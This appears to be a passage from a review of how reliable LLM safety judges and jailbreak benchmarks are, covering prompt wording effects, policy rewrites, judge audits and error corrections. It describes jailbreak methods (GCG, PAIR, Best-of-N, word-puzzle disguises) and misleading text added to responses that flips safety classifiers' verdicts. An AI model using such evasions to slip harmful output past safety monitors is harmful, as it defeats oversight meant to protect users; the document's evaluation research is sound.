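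A second test in the same study is closer to ordinary judging. The judge ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then received the same requests a day later. It gave the same full ranking in 78 requests, the same first place in 95, and the same order for 98.6% of pairs. Replays on the same day agreed about as often as replays on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so an overnight change to the model is unlikely to explain the differences. The three next-day figures describe the same verdicts, so a benchmark's makers could call their judge unstable or almost perfectly stable depending on which figure they published. For a leaderboard, the figure for pairs is probably the most useful, provided readers also learn how close the pairs were.

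### Twelve wordings of one definition of harm

Rewording the judge's instructions can change measured harmful-response rates far more than rerunning the judge does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the responses under 12 prompts. Every prompt defined a harmful response in the same way, as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the harmful behaviour.

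Zhang varied whether the judge was told to assess the response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether it was given the persona of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, making 12 prompts. The table shows three of them and the range over all 12.

| Target model | Claim by claim, persona, version 2 | Whole response, persona, version 1 | Whole response, no persona, version 3 | Range over 12 prompts |
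|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 29.0% | 37.5% | 13.3–37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 7.9–26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 4.8–21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 3.9–17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0–4.2% |

Neither of the planned differences between prompts mattered much. The average harmful rate was 10.7% with claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% with whole-response prompts, and the persona lowered the average from 12.9% to 11.4%. Most of the variation came from rewording prompts within a combination of these features, which alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20 points. In one combination, DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% with the instruction "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with the similar instruction "Determine whether AI responses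 contain harmful content based on a rubric".

The third version was the strictest in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the judge stricter, but that can't be the whole explanation because the third versions without a persona were about as strict. Zhang did not rerun any prompt unchanged, but random variation between runs is far too small to explain these shifts. Even if two reruns disagreed on 10% of verdicts, this variation would add a standard error of only 1.1 points to a rate from 400 responses.

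The ranking changed much less than the rates. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 was the safest, once in a tie with GPT-4.1. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.89, which corresponds to fewer than one swapped pair out of 15. A stricter judge raised most models' rates without changing the order much, as with the 25-point shift in UniSAFE's text tasks.

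The middle ranks did move. Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted a reversal whenever two models' order differed between any two of the 12 prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed in 83.6% of these draws. Closely ranked models have many chances to reverse under this rule, so the figure doesn't mean that rewording the prompt swaps them 84% of the time. In the published rates, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places under two prompts and tie under a third. The only other swap is between Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under one prompt.

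Changing the judge's prompt would affect which models pass a fixed threshold far more than it affects the ranking. If a company accepted only models with a harmful rate below 10%, Kimi K2.5 would pass under six of the 12 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three.

Copyright requests account for most of the shift. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 requests, so it could move the overall rate by 9.9 points, while all the other categories together could move it by at most 2.7. The definition of harm probably explains this, because "actionable information" naturally describes instructions for making a weapon, but it is hard to say whether it covers a close paraphrase of a novel. A clearer rule for copyright, or a separate score, might make the benchmark much less sensitive to wording.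 Zhang had no human labels for the disputed responses, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

A supplement used three judge models, each with different prompts. Sonnet used the first two claim-by-claim versions, MiniMax M2 the first two whole-response versions, and GLM-5 all the third versions, which were the strictest. GLM-5 gave the highest average harmful rate, 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. The supplement alone can't show whether the judge or the wording caused the difference. The main experiment suggests it was the wording, because Sonnet averaged 17.0% there with the same third versions. GLM-5 was therefore probably more lenient than Sonnet. MiniMax M2 probably was too, because Sonnet averaged 11.6% on MiniMax M2's prompts.

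### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Zhang's 12 prompts shared a definition of harm, but nobody checked that they were otherwise equivalent. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, checked for equivalence when they rewrote a six-point safety policy for agents. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions, including the force of the rule, its exceptions and what the judge should do when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every dimension unchanged.

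Three kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The first changed the grammar, such as from active to passive, the second replaced words with synonyms, and the third moved an exception from inside a rule to the front. For example, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" became a statement that sharing is acceptable once authorization has been verified, followed by a statement that sharing without it is a violation. Two other kinds deliberately changed the policy a little, for instance by weakening "must not" to "should avoid".

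To separate the effect of a rewrite from random variation, Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on the original policy, at temperature zero. They then subtracted the rate at which these identical runs disagreed:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share of identical reruns that disagree

They also tested replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, which should affect the judge's verdicts. The lenient policy covers the same six points but tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

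| Judge | Identical reruns that disagree | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

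About 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed after an equivalent rewrite of the policy, but nearly as many changed when the policy stayed the same. Without subtracting that baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 8.7% of its verdicts after a rewrite. Moving an exception had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, where it flipped 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline.

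In one such flip, DeepSeek judged an agent that had rewritten an article from a public health website and posted it on a blog. The human annotators labelled this safe, and DeepSeek agreed in all three runs that used the original policy. After the exception moved to the front, DeepSeek returned "unsafe" and cited the rule against sharing private information without authorization, although the article was public. The new position may have made the judge give more weight to the word "authorization". The dispute was about copyright, as in HarmBench.

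The subtraction may remove slightly too much. Weng and colleagues appear to compare each rewritten verdict with the majority of the three original runs, which varies less than a single run. If a judge calls a case unsafe one time in ten, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a new run disagrees with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. This would lower the excess most for the judges whose reruns vary most, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-sol. It could also help explain the negative result for GPT-5.6-sol, which may be a little more sensitive to wording than the table suggests.

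The judges clearly responded to the policy, since 515 of the 516 changes after the switch from strict to lenient were from "unsafe" to "safe". But three-quarters of these test cases were clear ones, which the benchmark's annotators had labeled the same way under a strict and a lenient standard. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 59% of the clear cases and DeepSeek on 68%. The annotators' two standards were not identical to the two policies, so some of these changes may be justified. Still, the judges probably often followed the policy's general tone when they should have looked more closely at what the agent did.

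### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results in a Policy Invariance Score (PIS), which runs from 0 to 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U])

E is the rate of excess flips under equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that went from "unsafe" to "safe". U is the share of a judge's flips that were unreasonable, meaning an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear case.

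For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, D is 0.992 and U is 0.18. The three terms in the brackets are 0.0044, 0.0024 and 0.054, which add up to 0.0608. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.304, so the score is 0.70.

Nearly 90% of that deduction comes from U, even though E has the largest weight. E is a small percentage of all verdicts, while U is a percentage of the flips and so tends to be much larger. GPT-5.6-sol has no deduction for E or D, yet scores only 0.54 because its U is 31%.

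U is a poor basis for comparing judges because it measures where the flips fell, regardless of how many there were. A judge that changed one verdict in 10,000 would have a U of 100%, and so score zero, if that one flip was unreasonable. U also depends on the mix of test cases. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, and half of GPT-5.4-mini's relevant test cases were clear, so flips spread evenly across all cases and rewrites would give a U of 30%. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, two-thirds of the cases were clear, so an even spread would give 40%, which is above GPT-5.6-sol's actual 31%. GPT-5.6-sol's flips on clear cases deserve attention, but it had no excess flips overall, so they look like ordinary run-to-run variation.

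The researchers chose the weights based on their own view of which failures matter most, and the multiplier of 5 puts the worst result they observed close to zero. With a multiplier of 2, GPT-5.4-mini would score 0.88 and move from their "Moderate" band to "Robust", while DeepSeek would go from 0.28 ("Unreliable") to 0.71 ("Moderate"). Changing the multiplier doesn't change the order of the judges unless several of them reach zero.

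The judges' ranking changed with the policy. Weng and colleagues wrote a second base policy around the benchmark's risk categories and repeated the experiment. GPT-5.4-mini, which had the fewest excess flips of the four small judges under the first policy, had the most under the second (6.1%). Claude Haiku's excess flip rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini's 0.64.

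DeepSeek's score also changed when the policy stayed the same, to 0.48 in a later round with the same method. Weng and colleagues mention that the provider may have updated the model between rounds. Their score has the same weakness they set out to expose in other leaderboards, because it ranks judges by a single number that depends on the wording of a policy and the date of the test.

### The Judge Card

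Weng and colleagues also propose a more useful remedy, a standard report called a Judge Card. It records the model version and test date, the policy, the sample of cases, the temperature and the rules for reading the judge's output. It also reports the disagreement between identical reruns, the excess flips for each kind of rewrite with confidence intervals, the number of strict-to-lenient changes in each direction, and the breakdown behind U. The card includes the combined score, which readers can recalculate if they disagree with the weights.

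Separate entries are especially helpful when a judge returns unreadable output, as Gemini 3 Flash did for 153 of 735 rewritten policies in the main test. Excluding these gives it 7.6% excess flips and a score of 0.41, while counting them all as flips gives 26.6% and 0.03. The card shows both results, but a leaderboard would have to use only one.

The card would be better if it also reported recall and specificity against human labels, because stability means little without them. A judge could get a perfect PIS of 1 without reading the agent's record, by answering "unsafe" under every policy except the lenient one. The card also has no field for the observation format or the program that runs the judge, both of which can change how judges rank. Its flip rates are averages over cases from many agents, which hides any difference between agents, so the makers of a leaderboard should rescore every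 agent under several equivalent policies and publish the range of ranks.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* shows why reports of these experiments should cover individual verdicts as well as totals. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on a larger share of prompts than an unchanged rerun did, by 6.7 percentage points, but hardly moved the total. Having the judge return only a label made that share 28.2 points larger than in a rerun and lowered the total by about four points.

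### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

A judge that gives the same verdict under every wording may be following the policy closely, or it may be ignoring the policy and relying on what it learned about safety in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* by giving 13 judges definitions of safety that differ from the usual one. Most of the test material was requests to a chatbot, not agents' runs. Human labels for each request's topic and severity made it possible to work out the correct answer under any definition.

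The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. High accuracy under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that a judge is using the policy it was given.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of safety in the judges' instructions. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for support services. Following these definitions would have meant changing more than 15% of verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Some of those changes may have been random, in which case the judges followed the new definitions even less closely.

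The judges could understand unusual rules, and most labelled the requests correctly when only ball sports counted as unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabelled 15% to 45% of the requests that are normally unsafe but were safe under the sports rule. Models seem to have difficulty when a rule contradicts what they learned in training.

An experiment with neutral labels supports this explanation. Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into "class 1" and "class 2". The judges made more than twice as many of the required changes, though still not all.

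These results seem to conflict with the large strict-to-lenient shifts that Weng and colleagues found. But the studies used different judges and material, and agents' runs may leave more room for interpretation than a request about self-harm does. The tests also differed. Weng and colleagues mainly checked the direction of the changes, while Alloula and colleagues knew which verdicts should change. A judge that became more lenient about everything could do well on the first test and still fail the second.

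The leaderboard for a benchmark with an unusual policy may therefore rank agents by the judge developer's idea of safety instead of the benchmark's own. Using several judges may not reveal the problem, because major developers have similar safety policies. Choosing the most accurate judge may not help either, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy under the standard definition and how readily it follows a new one. A more direct check is to label some cases whose correct verdict differs between the benchmark's policy and the conventional one, and see which policy the judge follows. If it follows the conventional one, neutral labels such as "class 1" might help, but Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also easier to mislead with false or irrelevant information.

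## Audits against human labels on unusual or attacked responses

A judge can be far less accurate on other responses than on those used to measure its published accuracy. The HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether a response carries out a harmful request, was right on 90% of HarmBench's validation set and 83% of a sample from another benchmark. When researchers rewrote that sample in the style of stories, the classifier's accuracy fell to 75%. On one group of responses that a different judge had flagged, its accuracy was 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

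Judges probably fail on unfamiliar responses because they have learned to rely on features that usually accompany harm, such as certain words or the absence of an apology. These cues are less reliable when a model refuses in an unusual way, when the response is in a language or style that was rare in the judge's training, or when an attack has distorted the text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 2.1. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook its distinctive safe responses for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

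Equal accuracy on every target model would not make the scores comparable either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful responses half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge still reports harmful-response rates of 46% and 60%, because its recall and false-positive rate differ between the models. An audit therefore has to report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each target model.

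### Changes of style and misleading text

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labellers who could not see the original labels gave the same label to at least 99% of the rewrites, so the rewriting changed the style without changing the harm. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original wording and added text meant to mislead the judge. They tried three such additions, and the last column shows the one that was most damaging for most of the judges.

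| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, stories | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, stories | Accuracy, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 91% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 90% | 4% | 2% | 84% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 75% | 12% | 36% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 63% | 50% | 70% | 54% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses when they were written as stories, a rise of 24 percentage points in its miss rate. The four judges still ranked in the same order by accuracy in all three styles. Only the deliberately misleading text changed that order, because WildGuard missed every harmful response and fell from first to last. Judges' rankings on ordinary responses are therefore a poor guide to which judge will withstand an adversary.

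The change of style matters more for a leaderboard of target models. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 30% of the time, but one tends to write in a narrative style. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would label about 29% of that model's responses harmful and 42% of the other's, a 13-point gap due only to style. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for stress-testing judges, found similar weaknesses across four judges and four benchmarks. Changes in formatting, wording or length could cause failures, and no judge was reliable throughout.

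*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also tested whether adding misleading text to harmful responses would reverse the verdicts of judges that had correctly flagged them. With three small general-purpose models as judges, at least one of four kinds of added text reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses, compared with only 3% for the HarmBench classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's internal weights reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two annotators reviewed 80 reversed cases and, after settling their disagreements, still judged all 80 harmful. In two of those cases, the added text had at first misled one of the annotators.

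### An audit in Chinese

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven judges on 37,660 responses to Chinese requests. Four target models each answered 538 plain requests and 8,877 disguised versions of them, which used 21 techniques such as role-play, translation and word puzzles. These are the judges' results on the disguised requests:

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
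|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% | 82.7% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% | 80.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 82.1% |

Only about 20% of these responses were unsafe, so a judge that passed everything would have been about 80% accurate. The respectable accuracy of six of the seven judges is therefore weak evidence that they can detect unsafe responses. A different judge ranks first on each of recall, precision and accuracy. Qwen3Guard's rank also depends on how the cases it labels disputed are counted. They count as safe in the table, and counting them as unsafe raises its recall to 60.2% and its false-positive rate to 14.9%.

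PolyGuard flagged a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones. If its error rates were the same for every target model, it would rank the models in reverse order of safety. It would flag about 61% of responses from Kimi-K2.5, which had the highest unsafe rate (30%), and about 66% from Qwen3.5, which had the lowest (12%).

None of the seven judges caught more than 26% of the unsafe responses to one kind of word puzzle, or more than 14% to another. Both kinds spread the harmful meaning across several lines. They produced about a quarter of all the unsafe responses, which is too few to fully explain the judges' low recall. A judge that missed all of these and caught every other unsafe response would have had a recall of 76%, well above the best of the seven.

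It is hard to say how much of the failure comes from the language, because the disguises and the definition of harm changed too. WildGuard caught 98% of the harmful responses in Eiras and colleagues' original sample and only 23% here. Under the policy Yang and colleagues applied, a faithful translation of a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures is unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard judged that translation safe, as many people would. Most judges rarely disagreed with the reference labels on the plain requests, but only 39 of those 2,152 responses were unsafe, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judges recognise harm in Chinese.

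The reference labels are also only partly human. Three strong language models labelled every response, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Safety experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases and 40% or 80% of the rest, depending on how much the models disagreed. An error common to all three models would usually have gone uncorrected, because the experts didn't check most of the unanimous cases.

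### Near-chance accuracy on responses already flagged

The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that safety judges do little better than chance on attacked responses. It used 100 HarmBench requests and four target models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. There were five ways of eliciting harm:

- direct requests, repeated many times
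- GCG, which optimises a prompt automatically
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that also uses a judge's verdicts as feedback
- PAIR, in which a second model revises the request
- Best-of-N, which tries many slightly varied copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study

People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts look right, because the paper also says that each step up the scale has fewer responses than the last, in which case the top three levels can't hold more than 60% of the total.

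Schwinn and colleagues then drew a balanced set of 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. They tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. The hardest attack to judge varied by target model. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average, and accuracy also varied across harm categories and individual requests.

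Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The lowest value came from GCG-REINFORCE, the attack that uses a judge's feedback.

The main limit of this audit is that people labelled only responses that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which any competent judge would label harmless, so the harmless responses that remained were those that look most harmful. In an invented example, StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and people find 220 of the 1,000 harmful. A second judge catches 60% of these 220 and wrongly flags half of the other 780, so it would be 55% accurate on a balanced sample of the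 flagged responses. If the remaining 9,000 are plain refusals and the second judge labels them all harmless, it is right on 95% of the 10,000.

Llama Guard 3's results in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper did not restrict its human checks to flagged responses, and the judge agreed with the annotators' consensus on 92 of 97 responses (kappa 0.90). All five errors were harmless responses that the judge had flagged.

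But a judge with high overall accuracy can still produce a misleading attack success rate. In the invented example, the second judge is 95% accurate, yet only 132 (25%) of the 522 responses it flags are harmful. The attack success rate counts every flagged response, so most of the apparent successes would be false.

### How repeated sampling collects false positives

Many attack benchmarks count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of the responses to it. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in K responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. For a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, this gives:

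| Responses per request | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

With 10,000 tries per request, this judge would report that nearly every request had succeeded, even against a model that never gave a harmful response. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies the same problem in choosing answers with an imperfect checker, proves that false positives add at most K × f to the success rate, where K is the number of tries and f is the false positive rate. With ten tries, this judge's false positives would add at most one percentage point.

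The flags are least reliable where the target model is safest. Suppose the same judge catches 90% of harmful responses. If a request gets a harmful response 10% of the time, 99% of the judge's flags are right, but if it gets one 0.01% of the time, only 8% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) measured this effect in mathematics, where human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The share that was wrong rose from 28% to 35% and then 49% as problems took more attempts to get an accepted solution.

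Selecting responses with an error-prone judge can change how attacks rank. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on it. They also found that further optimising the attacks did not make responses more harmful. This result is weaker than it looks, because StrongREJECT had already filtered out refusals, which would probably have been common at the start of optimisation.

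Repeated sampling doesn't always inflate the score. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the Schwinn audit, two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than single responses, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when a single flag among thousands of responses decides the result.

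Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. The real gain will probably be smaller, since responses to the same request may share the features that caused the judge's error. Running the judge again on the same response is not a substitute, because a judge that mislabels a response once tends to mislabel it again.

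Success rates for attacks that get different numbers of tries are not comparable, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 responses per request and the second had one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

### Correcting a measured rate

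Gao's calibration test shows how much judge error can change a harmful-response rate. It used 596 HarmBench responses that each had labels from three people. The published figures imply that 270 of them, or 45.3%, were harmful by majority vote, so the rates that each judge would have reported can be worked out:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
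| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The last three are small general-purpose models. Gao ran them with an untuned prompt and cut each response to 512 tokens, so larger judges would probably miss less.

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes false flags but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. The result is the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged, which equals recall times the true rate. It is accurate only when recall is close to 100%, as it is for the HarmBench classifier. For the other three judges, the flagged rate was already too low, and multiplying by precision lowers it further.

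Solving the error equation for the true rate p corrects both kinds of error:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here q is the reported rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless responses, so f is 16.0%, and the formula gives (0.529 − 0.160) / (0.974 − 0.160) = 0.453. This necessarily matches the true rate because the error rates come from the same 596 responses.

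The harder test is to take the classifier's precision and error rates from those responses and apply them to a new target model. In these invented cases, the new model's true rate is 5% and the judge's recall is still 97.4%:

| Judge's false-positive rate on the new model | Reported rate | × borrowed precision | Formula with borrowed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, as before | 20.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
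| 25% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 8.0% | −7.8% |

The first row shows the formula's advantage. Precision falls when harm is rarer, so a precision measured on a test set where half the responses are harmful is far too high for a safe model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues say their correction remains unbiased under distribution shift, and in the first row it does. In the other two rows, the judge's false-alarm rate is different on the new model, so the formula also fails and can return an impossible negative rate.

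Correcting a nearly accurate score with error rates from a different kind of text can also make it worse. In the style example, the HarmBench classifier's score for the storyteller is 29%, close to the true 30%, because its missed harm and false flags almost cancel out. Correcting that score with the error rates from plain text lowers it to 11%.

Fiedler examined biology questions on which a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points. The formula divides by r − f, which is smaller for weaker judges, so a weaker judge magnifies any mismatch in error rates more. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval for the gap from −64 to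 +53 points. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equal and the judge's error rates on them did not differ detectably, the shared correction still produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

A different method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores to refine them. In biology, it got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at about 15 points. When a judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels.

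A correction also needs more labels than most audits collect. With the HarmBench classifier's 596 labelled responses and an unlimited number of new responses for it to judge, the standard error formula gives a 95% margin of about 3 points for a model with a true rate of 45%. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the margin is 4.6 points, nearly as large as the rate, because almost all the model's responses are harmless and any error in the estimated false positive rate, f, affects them all. Two models with true rates of 4% and 7% would be hard to tell apart if each needed its own sample of this size to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, one shared sample is enough, because the error in f largely cancels out of the difference.

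Recall can be estimated only if the labelled sample includes responses that the judge passed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a protective tool for agents, audited equal numbers of attacks that its judges had called successes and failures. Agreement was 94% for one judge and 98% for the other, and every error was a failed attack that the judge had called a success. Because the sample was split equally between the two verdicts, anyone using these percentages to correct an attack success rate would first have to weight each half by how often the judge returns that verdict.

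### Test sets of easy and hard cases

Schwinn and colleagues propose avoiding the worst errors rather than correcting for them. They ranked their 100 requests by how accurately the four judges labelled the responses, and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy on these is 70%. The paper gives the average for all 100 as 57% in one place and 53% in another, which implies an average of about 41% to 48% on the other 59, worse than guessing.

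Some of the improvement is likely luck, because the same labels were used to choose the 41 requests and to score them. The balanced set has about 27 responses per request. By a rough calculation, one to six points of the gain would disappear on new responses, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. Even 70% accuracy is modest for a benchmark meant to be reliable, though it was again measured on responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

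A more basic objection is that keeping only the easily judged requests changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose model A gives harmful responses to 5% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, while model B gives them to 10% of each. Over all 100 requests, A's rate is about 20% and B's is 10%. On the 41 easy requests alone, A's rate is half of B's, so A would look safer even if the judge made no mistakes. The hard requests may also include some of the most important harms. Schwinn and colleagues themselves suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

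There can be good reasons to remove a request from a benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from a published set of jailbreak tests and found that answering only one would clearly break the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Dropping such prompts makes the measure more valid, and people can check each request against the policy before running any judge. Judge accuracy is a poor basis for removing requests, because a request may be hard to judge and still be plainly harmful. A benchmark could use ReliableBench for automatic scoring, have people label a sample of responses to the other 59 requests, and report the two sets of results separately.

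JudgeStressTest, the companion set for testing new judges, contains the 971 responses from the balanced data that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. To check that these cases are hard in general, Schwinn and colleagues held out each judge in turn and measured its accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the judges, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would not have dropped. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of these four would do little to correct its members.

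Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label causes every correct judge to be marked wrong. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' verdicts, they agreed with 95%. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong, about 137 responses are mislabelled. Most of these could have ended up in JudgeStressTest, where they would make up as much as a seventh of the responses. A new judge could then score 100% only by matching the labellers' errors.

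## Comparisons between safety benchmarks and with outside measures

One benchmark's score would not measure safety in general, even if the judge were perfectly accurate. A company choosing an agent to read its customers' email may have only one published safety score for each candidate model. That score helps only if the benchmark tests the behaviour the company cares about, or if the score predicts that behaviour. Researchers check this by ranking the same models on several benchmarks and comparing the results with outside measures.

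### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have two standard checks on whether a test measures the trait it is named for. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same trait rank people in a similar order, and discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these checks as conditions on loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on an underlying trait. If benchmarks a and b are meant to measure a trait and benchmark d is not, then a and b should both have positive loadings on that trait, and d's loading should be smaller than either.

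Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for analysis. Capability benchmarks agreed well with one another, whether or not they declared the same subject. Safety benchmarks often did not, even when they shared a subject. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours.

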